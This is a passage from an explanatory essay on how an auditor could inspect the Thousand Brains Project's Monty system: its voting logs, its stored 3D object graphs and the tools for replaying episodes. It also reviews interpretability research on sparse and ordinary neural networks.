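Leadholm and colleagues tested voting with the eye-like agent, which looked at household objects in new rotations and with noise added. They replaced its single small patch with a grid of patches that moved together, each connected to its own module. One version had eight modules. Every module could vote with every other, and an episode ended as soon as two modules had finished. As the number of modules grew, Monty needed far fewer steps, while its accuracy stayed about level.

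A forum member, John_Doe, had argued that voting would be very unreliable with noisy input. The experiment is evidence against this for Monty, at least at the noise levels tested. All the sensors were cameras in a fixed grid, so the experiment did not test voting between separate fingers or between senses.

Voting may not account for all of the improvement. Only two modules had to finish, however many were running, and the two fastest of eight will usually finish before the two fastest of three, even if the modules never communicate. Running the same modules with voting switched off would show how much of the improvement comes from voting.

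The stopping rule also means that an auditor can't assume most modules reached the answer Monty reports. In a system with eight modules, six may not have reached an answer when Monty reports its result. A module with no model of the object may even have ended with "no match" while the others continued.

### What a log of votes would contain

A complete log would list the object names, rotations, locations and scores that each module sent at each step. An auditor could use it to see which objects a module had as candidates, when it dropped one and when the modules began to agree. In the current experiments, the names are easy to understand because Monty learned them from labels.

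An auditor could store one set of votes per module, together with the positions of the sensors, and calculate the rest, because the sets that one module sends to different receivers differ only in the shift *Q*⁻¹*d*. Eight fully connected modules exchange 56 sets at each step, of which the auditor would store 8. A thousand modules would exchange 999,000, of which the auditor would store 1,000.

A vote contains neither the sender's object model nor the features it has sensed. Two modules could both vote for "mug" even if one has a detailed model and the other has learned only the rim. An auditor also couldn't tell from the log whether a module preferred a jar because of the shape of its wall or its colour.

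The user firemanc asked for this missing explanation in *Reasoning in CMP message* and suggested that modules send the reasons for their votes, such as which features matched well or poorly and which alternatives they had rejected. Other modules could then check these reasons and give more weight to votes with better evidence.

Niels Leadholm replied that the project deliberately keeps votes simple because modules may have different models, especially if they use different senses, and a module would need another's entire model to understand its reasoning. He also considered it biologically implausible for columns to share so much, and the object's identity and rotation seemed to him enough for robust perception. These are good arguments for limiting what modules send each other, but an auditor could still record how each module's evidence changes internally, so the lack of reasons in votes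 is a limit of the vote log and not of Monty as a whole.

An auditor also can't tell from the logged scores how much evidence a module has collected, because scaling always gives the module's best hypothesis a score of 1, whether it has 3 points of evidence or 300. The scores show only how far behind the runners-up are in relative terms. If "mug" is missing from a module's votes, the module may never have learned a mug, or its mug hypotheses may have scaled scores just below 0.8. A module that received no new sensory input sends no vote, so a missing vote doesn't mean that the module's hypotheses have changed.

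### When modules use different names

In the example, both modules used the name "mug". The Thousand Brains Project explains that voting currently depends on modules sharing the same name for the same object, which the labels given during learning ensure. A module that learns without labels assigns its own names, so one module's "object 17" might be another's "object 4", and neither module could use the other's vote.

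Reference frames cause a similar problem. The documentation assumes that the modules learned their models at the same time and therefore use the same coordinates. If one module measures locations from the centre of the mug and another from the handle, every vote between them will be off by about 7 centimetres and will need correcting before the receiver can use it.

The project plans to have modules learn which names tend to occur together, as the neural columns learn which codes do. This could eventually link models that share no structure, such as those of a cow's appearance and its mooing, or of an object and the word for it.

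Such links could save an auditor a lot of separate testing. After identifying object 17 in one module as a mug, the auditor could follow the links to its counterpart in every other module. But a link only shows that two models were often active together. If a cup usually stands on a saucer, one module's cup model might become linked to another's saucer model, and an auditor who assumed that linked models represent the same object would label the saucer model as a cup.

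The need for shared names is a documented limit of the current software. The translation errors are inferred from how associative learning works, and nobody seems to have looked for them yet, because the published voting experiment used labels.

### Votes that return to their source

Suppose the right finger touches the mug's handle once and then joins the left finger on the wall, which fits both a mug and a jar. The right module votes for the mug. That vote breaks the left module's tie between the two objects, so the left module votes for the mug at the next step. The right module then adds the left module's vote to its own evidence. After ten steps, each module has gained several points from the other, and a log of the tenth step would show both voting for the mug with a score of 1. The modules would look as if they had reached the same conclusion independently, even though only the right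 finger had touched the handle.

This follows from the update rule, in which a module adds votes to the same score as its own observations and then sends that score out again. By default it also keeps old evidence at full weight, so points from early votes remain in the total until the end of the episode. In its forum replies, the project confirms that a module sends its hypotheses at every step, even if it has sent them before. No published experiment has measured how much of a typical consensus consists of such echoes.

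At each step, an observation can add up to 2 points to a hypothesis's evidence, and the averaged votes can add up to 1. If a hypothesis received the maximum from both, a third of its gains would come from votes. If it fit the observations less well, most of its evidence could come from other modules' votes.

An auditor with access to the modules can separate the effects of observations and votes by keeping a running total of each for every hypothesis. In the example, the auditor would see from the left module's totals that its own observations never favoured the mug over the jar. The totals identify only the direct source of a module's preference, because the votes it received may have depended on earlier votes.

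To trace the belief further back, the auditor could replay the recorded observations without voting, or without one module's votes, and see whether the conclusion changes. The replay has to use the recorded observations because, in a live run, different beliefs could lead Monty to move its sensors elsewhere, and the auditor would be comparing two different explorations. Adding up each module's contributions would be less reliable, because the scaling changes the size of a vote whenever the sender's highest or lowest score changes. These methods are inferences from the algorithm, but they need only data that a programmer could record.

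### Can a wrong majority win?

In Monty, a module that receives votes averages the nearby ones rather than adding them up. If seven modules vote for a jar and one for a mug, an undecided module adds about 1 point to each hypothesis. A single module that has felt a handle can therefore have as much influence as all the others together. This helps in Mounir's forum example, where one module has seen only a cylinder, another has also seen the handle, and the vote lets the first recognise the mug.

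This depends on the default threshold of 0.8, at which a module sends only votes in favour of its leading hypotheses. If a lower threshold let negative votes through, the size of the majority would matter. For example, if one vote of 1 and seven votes of −0.5 landed equally close to the same mug hypothesis, they would average about −0.3 and the mug would lose evidence.

A correct minority can still lose under the default settings. For example, Monty might learn a red mug and a white jar of the same size, and then be shown a white mug. Most modules sense only the wall. At each step they give the jar 2 points, for shape and colour, and the red mug 1 point, for shape alone. They soon stop sending votes for the red mug. One module sometimes has its sensor on the handle, where the red mug earns 1 point and the jar loses 1 because its model has nothing there.

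Without voting, this module's mug hypothesis gains 2 points over the jar with each step on the handle and loses 1 with each step on the wall, so it stays ahead if more than a third of the sensor's steps are on the handle. The other modules' votes add about 1 point per step to the jar. The mug then gains only 1 point with each step on the handle and loses 2 with each step on the wall, so it stays ahead only if more than two thirds of the steps are on the handle. If the share is between a third and two thirds, on its own the module would recognise the mug, but with the votes it identifies the object as the jar.

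The neural columns have some protection against this. Input from other columns only helps a column choose among objects that its own input supports, so it can't switch to the jar while its finger is on the handle. Once the finger returns to the wall, both objects fit again, and the other columns' support may lead the column to choose the jar. The number of columns in the majority could matter more than it does in Monty, because each one can contribute input to the jar cells.

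The rules allow votes to overturn a correct module this way, but nobody appears to have reported how often it happens. The accuracy in the 2025 experiment shows only that voting did not cause many more errors overall. Accuracy could stay level because votes rarely overturn a correct module, or because they fix about as many wrong answers as they introduce. To tell which, a researcher would have to compare each module's answers with and without votes on the same observations.

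An outvoted module also becomes harder to notice as the episode goes on. Early in the log, one module votes for a mug while the others vote for a jar, which is a reason to check what that module has sensed. Later they all vote for the jar. An auditor who wants to use agreement between modules as a check should therefore compare their evidence before the votes are added.

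## What can an auditor see inside Monty, and what would neural codes hide?

A log of votes contains each module's conclusions but not the models and observations behind them. Those are inside the learning modules, which an auditor can inspect because Monty is ordinary software. How much the auditor learns depends on how the modules store objects. They currently store each object as a set of points in three-dimensional space, which is much easier to read than the codes the theory attributes to the brain.

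### Drawing a stored mug

The Thousand Brains Project's *Logging and Analysis*, part of the software's documentation, explains how to inspect a trained module. A few lines of Python load the saved models as a dictionary that maps each object's name to its model. An auditor can use the key included in each model to look up which stored numbers are colours and which are curvatures.

One more command draws the model as a cloud of points that the auditor can turn with the mouse. The auditor can then check whether a module's model of the mug includes the handle by looking for points that stick out from the wall.

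The dictionary also lists every model in the module, so an auditor can show that a piece of knowledge is absent more easily than in most systems. If the dictionary has 77 entries, an auditor who draws all 77 models and finds no kettle can conclude that the module has no model of one.

A missing part is harder to interpret, because a model stores the points where the sensor found a surface but doesn't record which places the sensor never visited. The Thousand Brains Project's tutorial *Unsupervised Continual Learning* shows a module's model of a bowl after each of three encounters. The first model is incomplete, and later encounters fill it in. From the first model alone, an auditor couldn't tell a broken bowl from a whole one that Monty had only partly explored. A record of the sensor's path would let the auditor tell them apart.

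### Replaying an episode

To see what a module has inferred at a given moment, an auditor needs its hypotheses and the evidence for each. Leadholm and colleagues plotted this evidence for an episode in which Monty explored a red mug in the simulator, showing locations on three of the 77 objects Monty had learned. The values were fairly even at the start. Monty moved onto the handle, made a large movement to the rim and returned to the handle. The evidence for the other objects fell quickly, and the leading hypothesis soon matched the sensor's true position on the mug.

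The simulator tracks where the mug and the sensor are, so a person can check Monty's belief at every step. An auditor needs the whole path because only the arrangement of the patches Monty sensed identified the mug. Taken separately, these red patches, some curved and some flat, would have fitted a bowl just as well.

The documentation includes a script that draws similar pictures for each step of any logged episode. It handles up to four objects at a time, so an auditor would need 20 sets of pictures to see all 77. In practice the auditor would choose the objects with the most evidence. The other objects' scores may be many steps old, because Monty saves computation by not updating hypotheses that have fallen far behind the leader. A low score may therefore not reflect how well the object fits the latest observation.

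A replay can also explain a movement. In another published episode, Monty first sensed the handle of a spoon, which could also have been the handle of a fork. It then jumped to a place where the two objects differ, and the evidence shifted rapidly. Monty finds such a place by laying its two leading models over each other in their most likely poses. If the leading model has points *xᵢ* and its rival has points *yⱼ*, the sensor goes to the point

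i* = argmaxᵢ minⱼ ‖xᵢ − yⱼ‖

which is the point on the leading model that is furthest from any point on the rival. An auditor can repeat this calculation from the stored models and check that it gives the place the sensor went to. If it doesn't, something else caused the movement.

All this requires a detailed log, which Monty does not keep by default. The log includes the pixels the sensor receives at every step and quickly becomes very large, so the Thousand Brains Project advises using it for only a few episodes, and its example covers a single object. Monty can also keep a much smaller log of the target object and the sequence of actions, which is enough to reproduce an episode exactly.

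An auditor could therefore keep the small log for every episode and rerun only the suspicious ones with detailed logging on. The rerun would have to start from a copy of the models as they were at the time, with learning switched off, or it would add new points to the models under inspection. Rerunning episodes would work only in simulation. A physical robot never receives exactly the same sensations twice, so its detailed log would have to be recorded from the start.

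### The project's own tools

The project offers tbp.plot, a separate set of interactive tools for closer inspection. A user can step back and forth through a logged episode and watch the hypotheses change. Ramy Mounir demonstrated such displays in a December 2025 session, *Looking Inside Monty's "Brain"* (2025). He first showed the sensor's movements and all the hypotheses, then picked out single hypotheses, including some about the wrong objects.

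One display traces the path that a hypothesis implies on its object. This should be especially useful to an auditor, because many wrong hypotheses imply a path that leaves the object's surface, and a person can see this at a glance without knowing how Monty calculates evidence. Mounir also showed how Monty deletes hypotheses and samples new ones, and that many rotations remain equally likely around an axis of symmetry.

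The Thousand Brains Project plans to keep improving these displays indefinitely, and its *Improve tbp.plot Visualizations During Learning and Inference* gives debugging, research and teaching as the reasons. A developer who is debugging usually knows which episode went wrong, but an auditor may have to find one bad episode among thousands, and looking at pictures one by one is slow.

Inspection tools also need updating when the software changes. *Logging and Analysis* notes that most of the older animation functions were written for earlier kinds of learning module and probably no longer make sense.

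### Similarity and symmetry as checks

An auditor can also test whether a module's internal states make sense to a person. For example, Leadholm and colleagues compared ten objects and drew the results as a tree in which the objects with the most similar evidence join first. The tree has branches for cutlery, boxes and cups.

If the tree had grouped the fork with the cracker box, an auditor would have had good reason to look for a fault. A sensible tree is weaker evidence that the models are right, because it shows which objects are hard for the module to distinguish, and two poor models of cups could also resemble each other. Leadholm and colleagues selected ten objects whose grouping was obvious to people in advance. With unfamiliar machine parts, an auditor might not know what grouping to expect.

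Leadholm and colleagues checked the symmetries that Monty reports against geometry instead of human judgement. They tested all 77 objects, each in five new rotations and with noise. To compare a stored model in two supposedly equivalent rotations, they calculated the *Chamfer distance*, the average distance from each point in one rotated copy of the model to the nearest point in the other. This distance is close to zero for a plain bowl after any turn about its vertical axis, but larger for a mug, because the handle ends up where the other copy has no points.

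The small average distances Leadholm and colleagues found suggest that Monty's reports mostly correspond to real symmetry, but an average can hide a mismatch in a small part of an object. Suppose 5% of a mug's points are on the handle and, after a half turn, each is 4 centimetres from its nearest neighbour. These points would add only 2 millimetres to the average, equal to the standard deviation of the noise in the sensed locations, although a person looking at the two drawings would notice the handle immediately.

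Whether Monty reports symmetry also depends on a threshold setting. According to comments in the tutorial's configuration, the evidence for symmetry easily reaches the default threshold in long episodes. The Thousand Brains Project raised the threshold to 20 for the tutorial, called this a temporary fix and said it intends to find a more principled method. An auditor who reads "symmetric" in a log should therefore also check the threshold.

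### Models without labels

In the tutorial, Monty learned without labels and named its own models. A module with a finger-like sensor encountered a mug and a bowl three times each, in random rotations. On the first encounters it found no match in its memory, so it stored two new models, named "new_object_0" and "new_object_1". In the four later episodes it recognised both objects correctly, explored each for another 1,000 steps and added what it found to the existing model.

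The missing names are only a minor obstacle for an auditor of Monty, who can draw "new_object_1" and see that it is a bowl. Names would matter more for an object that is hard to identify by shape, such as a box with its contents listed on a label that Monty's sensor couldn't read.

A more serious problem is that recognition mistakes can merge two objects into one model or create two models of the same object. Clay and colleagues therefore have each learning module keep two lists. One matches each learned model to the true objects that contributed to it, and the other matches each true object to its models. Monty doesn't use these lists for recognition. In the forum thread *Some Questions from the Documentation*, Viviane Clay explains that they exist so experimenters can see what the module has merged or duplicated.

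Two averages, the mean number of objects per model and the mean number of models per object, summarise the lists. Both are 1 if the module has learned exactly one model for each object. Suppose instead that it has merged the mug and a cup into one model and stored the bowl twice. Its three models contain two, one and one objects, and the three objects have one, one and two models, so both averages are 1.33. An auditor would still need the full lists to find out which objects were merged or stored twice.

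The averages also help to interpret accuracy. If an answer counts as correct whenever the sensed object is one of those that contributed to the chosen model, a module that had merged every object into a single model would always be correct. An auditor could tell only from the number of objects per model that the module could not distinguish a mug from a spoon.

Merging can sometimes be useful. Clay points out that a module may need a general model of hot air balloons more than a detailed model of each one. Useful categories and mistakes both appear in the lists as one model with several sources, so an auditor would have to decide whether the merged objects belong together for the system's purpose. A model that combines two mugs may be a good concept of a mug, but if the system has to measure out medicine, combining a mug with a measuring cup could be dangerous.

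The lists are also a kind of codebook, and Monty can keep them only because the simulator identifies the object in every episode. Outside the simulator, someone would have to supply the objects' identities. An auditor without them could still search for merged models by drawing each model and looking for shapes that don't fit together, such as a second wall a few millimetres inside the first.

### A car with its tyres stored elsewhere

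Objects made of other objects cause a different difficulty. In Clay and colleagues' example of a car, one learning module recognises a tyre and sends its name and pose to a higher module, which stores them as a feature of the car. The car's model then has the tyre's name at four places but no information about what a tyre looks like, as with the logo on the mug in the theory.

In the forum thread *Monty and Graphs*, the developers confirm that a module can't send its models to other modules. To see the whole car, an auditor would therefore have to follow the references:

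1. Draw the car's model and find the points that have an object's name as a feature.
2. Look up which lower module sends input to this one. Monty stores these connections in a table.
3. Load the model with that name from the lower module.
4. Turn the model to match the stored pose and place it at that point on the car.

If the tyre's model also contains names, the auditor repeats the procedure one level down. A program could do this as long as the references are reliable. But the lower module may keep learning, and if it merges the tyre with a steering wheel, the car's model will refer to something different. None of the car model's own points will have changed, so an auditor who compared last month's version with today's would find them identical. These are inferences from the design, and there seem to be no published measurements of how often such merges happen.

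The auditor would therefore need copies of all the modules from the same moment. In the same thread, forum user Rich Morin asked for something similar, with time-stamped snapshots of each module's state and tags that describe what the data mean. Monty can already save its models after each pass through the training objects, and the tutorial uses these files to draw the bowl at three stages. A person or another program would still have to supply tags for models learned without labels.

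### Why Monty uses graphs

Clay and colleagues chose explicit three-dimensional graphs partly because, they write, these make visualisation more intuitive, improve interpretability and help with debugging. They don't believe the brain stores graphs with Cartesian coordinates.

The paper doesn't commit to keeping the graphs, and it says that later parts of the system may be "more powerful, albeit more inscrutable". The graphs are therefore a choice for the current stage of research, and an auditor shouldn't assume the design will stay readable.

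An auditor can read Monty's model of the mug because each point has coordinates in ordinary space and each feature has an entry in the key. This readability doesn't depend on sparse codes, which the default version of Monty doesn't use, or on having many modules, since a single module that stored its objects this way would be just as easy to read. A computer-aided design file has the same advantages. Monty is therefore good evidence that people can read explicit geometric models, but almost no evidence about whether they could read a thousand-brains system built from neurons.

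Even if SDRs return, they may first be used as object names, with the graphs left in place. In the Thousand Brains Project's proposal for composite objects, a lower module would send a code whose overlap with other codes shows how similar the objects are. An auditor reading the car's model could then see, without opening the lower module, that the car's tyre resembles a bicycle's. The project hasn't decided whether overlapping bits are the best way to represent similarity, and suggests using the similarity scores directly as an alternative. An auditor would probably prefer the scores, because converting them into codes loses some precision.

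The developers said in *Encoding Object Similarity in SDRs* that this work was not a current priority, so the graphs are unlikely to disappear soon. If someone did replace them with neural codes, an outside auditor could easily miss the change. All of Monty's modules use the same message format, so a neural module could send the same kind of votes as a graph module. A log of votes would look the same even though the models behind them had become unreadable.

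### The same mug in a neural column

Suppose one of Monty's modules used the circuit from the 2017 and 2019 simulations instead of a graph. The column would run in software, so an auditor could record every cell and read every connection, which no one can do in a living brain. The auditor would still have to translate this information to understand it.

| In Monty's graph | In the neural column | What the auditor would need |
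|---|---|---|
| The name "mug" | A random set of cells in layer 3 | A codebook of objects |
| A feature at a point | A set of mini-columns in layer 4 | A codebook of features |
| The point's coordinates | The position of the bump in each grid module | The spacing and orientation of each module |
| The link between point and feature | Connections between layers 4 and 6a | The connections, sorted by what each group detects |
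| A ranked list of hypotheses | Several codes active at once, without scores | A test of every codebook entry against the active cells |
| The list of stored objects | No counterpart | A search through the connections |

The codebook of features would be short, because the objects in the 2017 simulations drew their features from a shared set of at most 30. An auditor could present each feature to the column's sensor in turn and record which mini-columns respond.

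To build the codebook of objects, the auditor would have to replay known objects with learning off, as with Monty, and wait until only one code remained in layer 3 before recording the active cells. If the column confused the mug with a cup, the codebook would contain a wrong entry, and the auditor couldn't discover the error by looking at the code.

If Monty had an unexpected 78th model, the auditor would find it in the dictionary and could draw it. A neural column has no such dictionary, so the auditor would have to search the connections for any object that the replay left out.

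### Rebuilding the shape from connections

An auditor who knew the layer 3 code for the mug could try to recover the mug's shape without touching anything. Each layer 3 cell in the code has learned connections from the layer 4 cells that were active while the mug was explored. Layer 4 cells that connect to nearly all of these layer 3 cells probably belong to the mug, while those that connect to only a few belong to other objects that share some layer 3 cells with it. The selected cells' mini-columns give the features, and the cells' connections to layer 6a give the location codes.

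The auditor would still have to turn the location codes into distances. In the earlier ruler example, one grid module repeats every 3 centimetres and another repeats every 4. Suppose the first module is 1 centimetre into its cycle at the rim and at 0 at the handle, while the second is 2 centimetres into its cycle at the rim and 3 at the handle. The first module could have advanced by 2, 5, 8 centimetres and so on, and the second by 1, 5, 9 centimetres and so on. The shortest forward movement that fits both is 5 centimetres.

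A movement of 7 centimetres in the opposite direction also fits, because the two modules together repeat every 12 centimetres. A third module with a different spacing would normally rule out one of the answers. The random starting positions cancel out, so the same method would work for every object in the column. The auditor could repeat it for each pair of points and draw a mug much like the one in Monty's graph, but wouldn't know which way up it was.

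Nobody appears to have tried this on a simulated column. It should work best when the column has learned few objects. As the column nears capacity, each layer 4 cell takes part in so many combinations that the auditor would pick up pieces of other objects, much as the column begins to make false detections.

The same calculation shows that a decoder would be worth training if it learned to read the position of the bump in each module, because it would work for both the mug and the jar. A decoder that learned to translate whole location codes into places on the mug would be useless for the jar, whose codes start from different positions.

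### Decoding grid cells in rats

An auditor may not know the modules' spacing and orientation in advance, especially if the modules developed through learning. Research on real grid cells shows that some of this structure can be recovered from activity alone. Gardner, Hermansen and colleagues (2022) recorded from many hundreds of rat grid cells at once in *Toroidal topology of population activity in grid cells*.

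They started from the prediction that the states of a grid module should lie on the surface of a doughnut, or *torus*, because a bump of activity that leaves one edge of the module reappears at the opposite edge. Joining the top edge of a rubber sheet to its bottom edge makes a tube, and joining the two ends of the tube makes a doughnut.

To test this, Gardner and colleagues treated the activity of a module's cells at each moment as one point in a space with one dimension per cell. Over a whole recording, these points form a cloud. They then counted the pieces, loops and cavities in the cloud at different scales. They found one piece, two independent loops and one cavity, the same as in a doughnut, where one loop runs around the ring and the other around the tube.

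The analysis of shape did not require matching the activity to the rat's position at each moment. When the researchers did match them, places on the doughnut corresponded to places in the room, and each cell was most active at one place on the doughnut. The cells kept their positions on it in different environments and during sleep.

If the grid modules in a column behaved the same way, an auditor could map each module from one good recording and use that map for every object, without needing separate location codebooks for the mug, the jar and the jug. The result during sleep suggests that the map would apply even when no sensory input was arriving.

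But the doughnut doesn't show how many centimetres one trip around it represents, or which direction on it corresponds to up on the mug. The auditor would need at least a few known movements to set the scale and direction. The auditor also can't identify the room or object from the doughnut, because the same doughnut appears in all of them. In the theory, the combination of positions across several modules identifies the room or object, and the auditor would need the codebook of objects to name it.

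The method would also be harder to apply to a column than to a rat in a room. A rat is normally in one place, so each module has one bump. While a column's input still fits both a mug and a jar, each module has several bumps, and its activity is a mixture of points on the doughnut. An auditor could avoid this by using only recordings made after the column had recognised the object, but would miss how the column narrowed down the possibilities.

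Gardner and colleagues' rats also moved across surfaces, while a finger on a mug moves in three dimensions. Grid cells that encode three-dimensional space lack a regular lattice, so there is no reason to expect a doughnut.

An auditor can learn even less from random object names with this kind of analysis. Almost any two random codes share very few bits, so a cloud of them consists of isolated points at nearly equal distances. The auditor can learn from its shape roughly how many different objects the column recognised during the recording, but nothing about what they are.

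## Does sparsity make a network easier to read?

An auditor would have to decode a neural column from its cells and connections. Both are sparse, since few cells fire at once and each cell connects to a small part of the network. Researchers have tested whether sparsity makes other neural networks easier to read, but "sparsity" can refer to three properties, and evidence about one may not apply to the others.

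### Few active units, few connections, few bits

A network has *sparse activity* if only a few of its units are active at a time. It has *sparse connections* if most of the possible links between units are missing. Each link's strength is a number called a weight, and a missing link has a weight of zero. A *sparse code*, such as an SDR, represents one thing with a small set of active bits.

Sparse activity and sparse codes are easy to confuse. Suppose two networks each have a layer with 40 of its 2,048 units active, so the layers are equally sparse. In the first network, each active unit might represent a different property of the scene, such as "handle", "red" or "curved", and an auditor could read them one at a time. In the second, the 40 units might together form a random pattern that represents a mug, and no unit would mean anything alone.

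A unit that is rarely active can have many connections, as HTM's neurons do, and an auditor would need to read all of them to know everything that could affect the unit.

### Units with several unrelated meanings

A well-known unit in an early image-recognition network responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Researchers call a unit with several apparently unrelated meanings *polysemantic*. An auditor who sees this unit active can't tell whether the network has detected a cat or a car. Its connections are ambiguous too, because a link to a later unit might matter only for cats. If the auditor switches the unit off to test its role, the network may get worse at recognising both.

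Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Softmax Linear Units*, describe a possible cause of polysemanticity, the *superposition hypothesis*. According to this hypothesis, a network needs to represent more concepts than it has units, so it represents many of them as patterns across several units. For example, two units could represent three concepts as three directions in a plane, 120 degrees apart. The directions interfere with each other, but this does little harm if the concepts rarely occur together. A network with thousands of units has room for a great many directions that barely interfere. The forum post *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* distinguishes polysemanticity, which researchers observe in units, from superposition, which is a theory about how networks represent concepts.

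Sparse connections might reduce this mixing. If a concept is spread over 20 units, every later unit that uses it needs up to 20 links, and a network with few links can't provide that many. The effect of sparse activity is harder to predict. Competition between units might push each concept onto a single unit, but rarely active concepts can also share units with the least interference.

When objects are named with random SDRs, the names share cells by design. If a layer of 2,048 cells stores names for 400 objects, and each name uses 40 active cells, then each cell belongs to about eight unrelated names. The cells are therefore polysemantic even though the code is very sparse.

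### An early attempt with softmax linear units

Elhage and colleagues, who worked at Anthropic, tried to reduce mixing by making units compete. They changed the *activation function*, the rule that converts a unit's input into its output, in transformer language models. If *x* is the list of inputs to a layer, the new rule is

SoLU(x) = x × softmax(x)

where softmax converts the list into positive shares that add up to 1, with much larger shares for larger values. The inputs (4, 1, 4, 1) become roughly (2, 0, 2, 0), so the strong units suppress the weak ones. A concept on one unit, (4, 0, 0, 0), passes through almost unchanged, while a pattern spread evenly over four units, (1, 1, 1, 1), shrinks to a quarter of its size.

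In a blinded experiment, people looked at what activated each unit and tried to find a clear explanation quickly. They succeeded for 60% of units with the new rule and 35% without it, although the gain was smaller in the largest models. The test measured whether people could think of a plausible explanation, which is easier than showing that the explanation predicts what the unit does.

The new rule alone made a model perform like one 30–50% smaller. Elhage and colleagues recovered the lost performance by adding a step that rescales the layer's activity, but this step also strengthens patterns that the competition has just weakened. They concluded that some concepts were probably still spread across units as weaker activity, which would make them even harder to find. An auditor could therefore read more of such a model's units and still miss part of what it represents.

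### Transformers with mostly zero weights

The most detailed evidence about sparse connections comes from OpenAI. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained small language models on Python code. After each training step, they set all but the largest weights in every matrix to zero. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 remained. They also made activity mildly sparse, with one unit in four active.

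They then wrote 20 simple tasks in which the model must choose between two ways to continue a piece of code, such as closing a string with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, a program searched for the smallest set of units and connections, or *circuit*, that could still do the task with all other units frozen at their average activity. The circuits in a sparse model were about 16 times smaller than those in an ordinary, *dense* model that predicted code equally well.

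The freezing test shows that a circuit is sufficient for its task. When Gao and colleagues instead disabled the circuit and left the rest of the model intact, performance dropped severely, so the circuit was also necessary. They acknowledge that their circuits often fail a stricter test, which replaces units' activity with values from other inputs rather than freezing it at its average.

The circuit for quotation marks has 12 nodes, which are units or the channels between them, and nine connections. Early in the model, one unit detects any opening quotation mark, and another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. A later component uses the first signal to find the mark and the second to copy its type to the end of the string. The circuit's main components have only 41 connections to the rest of the model, so Gao and colleagues think someone could have found the circuit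 without knowing the task in advance.

They doubt this for a second circuit, which decides whether to close a list with one bracket or two. Its main components have 283 connections, and supporting components left out of the description have another 1,217. An auditor looking for knowledge that nobody suspected would face the same difficulty, because they would have no task to narrow the search.

Gao and colleagues used their understanding of the bracket circuit to predict a mistake. The model estimates how deeply a list is nested by averaging a signal for open brackets over all the preceding text. They reasoned that a very long list would dilute the average, so the model would close a nested list with only one bracket, and it did. Similarly capable dense models made the same mistake. Correctly predicting behaviour on new inputs is better evidence of understanding than a plausible description.

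Two successive layers in the circuit also wrote nearly the same signal to the same channel. Gao and colleagues removed the second signal and strengthened the first to compensate, after checking that this did little damage. They warn that merging apparent duplicates can hide superposition. An auditor who simplified a system with many similar models would face the same risk.

The sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing as dense models of similar ability. Gao and colleagues had not managed to go beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights while keeping the models readable, and they don't expect such models to match the leading models. They spent about a day on each of three circuits, chosen because they looked simple. Even in the sparse models, some concepts were spread over units that also had other functions.

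More sparsity also did not improve every measure of readability. When a model of fixed size had fewer connections, its circuits became smaller, but it was generally harder to replace its units with simple on–off switches without harming performance. Some units carry information in how active they are. One in the bracket model has three levels of activity, for text outside a list, inside a list and inside a nested list. Having fewer active units helped up to a point, but then gave a worse combination of ability and readability.

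### What a single connection does

A circuit shows what a weight does in one task, but the same weight may do something else in another. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, tested whether one short description can cover everything a weight does. They deleted a weight, recorded where the model's predictions changed, and had a language model write a rule describing those places. Deleting one weight, for example, changed predictions mainly around words such as "called" and "shouted".

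A rule passed if restoring the weight only where the rule applied recovered at least 75% of the lost performance, and restoring it everywhere else recovered at most 25%. The rule also had to apply to at most half of the text and keep working on text the language model had not seen.

| Model | Non-zero weights with a reliable description |
|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues' sparse model, trained on code | 15% |
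| Sparse model trained on simple stories | 9.6% |
| Dense model with the same design, trained on the same stories | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m, a dense model trained on general text | 0.4% |

The two story models are the fairest comparison, because they differ only in sparsity. Part of the gap may arise because a dense model spreads its computation across many more weights, so deleting one rarely has a measurable effect. Either way, an auditor would learn more from a typical weight in the sparse model. But even in the best model, about 85% of the non-zero weights had no reliable short description.

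### Ordinary units may be readable already

Much of this research started from the belief that units in ordinary networks are hopelessly mixed. In October 2026, Nick Cammarata, a researcher at the interpretability company Goodfire who helped find the original examples, argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that this belief rests on misread evidence. According to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), Cammarata now thinks the cat-and-car unit was detecting a V shape that cats and cars share.

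Cammarata retrained the same image network with ordinary improvements to its design, keeping its size and training data unchanged. In the retrained network, 99–100% of the units in the last layer were easy to interpret, compared with almost none in the original. The units in smaller versions covered broader categories, such as all cars instead of particular kinds, but did not combine unrelated things.

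Cammarata estimates that about 90% of units in the open language model Qwen3-32B have one main job, if positive and negative activity are counted separately. Another 7% or so have two related jobs, and 2–4% are not yet understood. Many apparently unrelated responses seem to develop step by step. For example, one unit first detected "iy", then "diy", and then also "do it yourself". Cammarata calls all of this a working hypothesis and says the percentages depend on how much weak activity is included and what counts as a single job.

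Cammarata's colleagues Tigges, Kowal and others (2026) tested the idea more formally in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, using a related model made of many specialised subnetworks, only a few of which are active for each *token*, or piece of text. When they switched off the weakest 92.2% of unit activations in the chosen subnetworks, the model's prediction error rose by only 2.9%. Given a written description of a unit, another model could tell with 95% accuracy whether the unit would fire on a passage, but this test was fairly easy because the comparison passages were random text, most of which has nothing to do with the unit's subject. In a harder test, token-by-token predictions of strong activity, based on the descriptions, were accurate enough to repair 73% of the repairable damage from removing the unit.

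inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, applied the same error limit to 23 open models. As the models in the Gemma 3 family get larger, the share of units they need for each token falls from 37.9% to 21.5%, but the number of units rises about twentyfold. For an auditor the number matters more than the share, since each active unit takes time to read.

One can also read a unit by what it contributes to the model's output. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), a study from Anthropic's fellows programme, describes a unit in Llama-3.1-8B that fires for both a password-cracking tool and the author of a Gospel. The unit adds the word "John" in both cases, for John the Ripper and John the Evangelist. In the sampled cases, a unit contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. Facts were usually spread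 over many units, but most of those units represented something related to the fact.

Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that circuits made of ordinary units can be as sparse as circuits made from *sparse autoencoders*, which are extra networks trained to separate a model's activity into simpler features. Sparse autoencoders became popular because individual units seemed to mix too many features to study directly.

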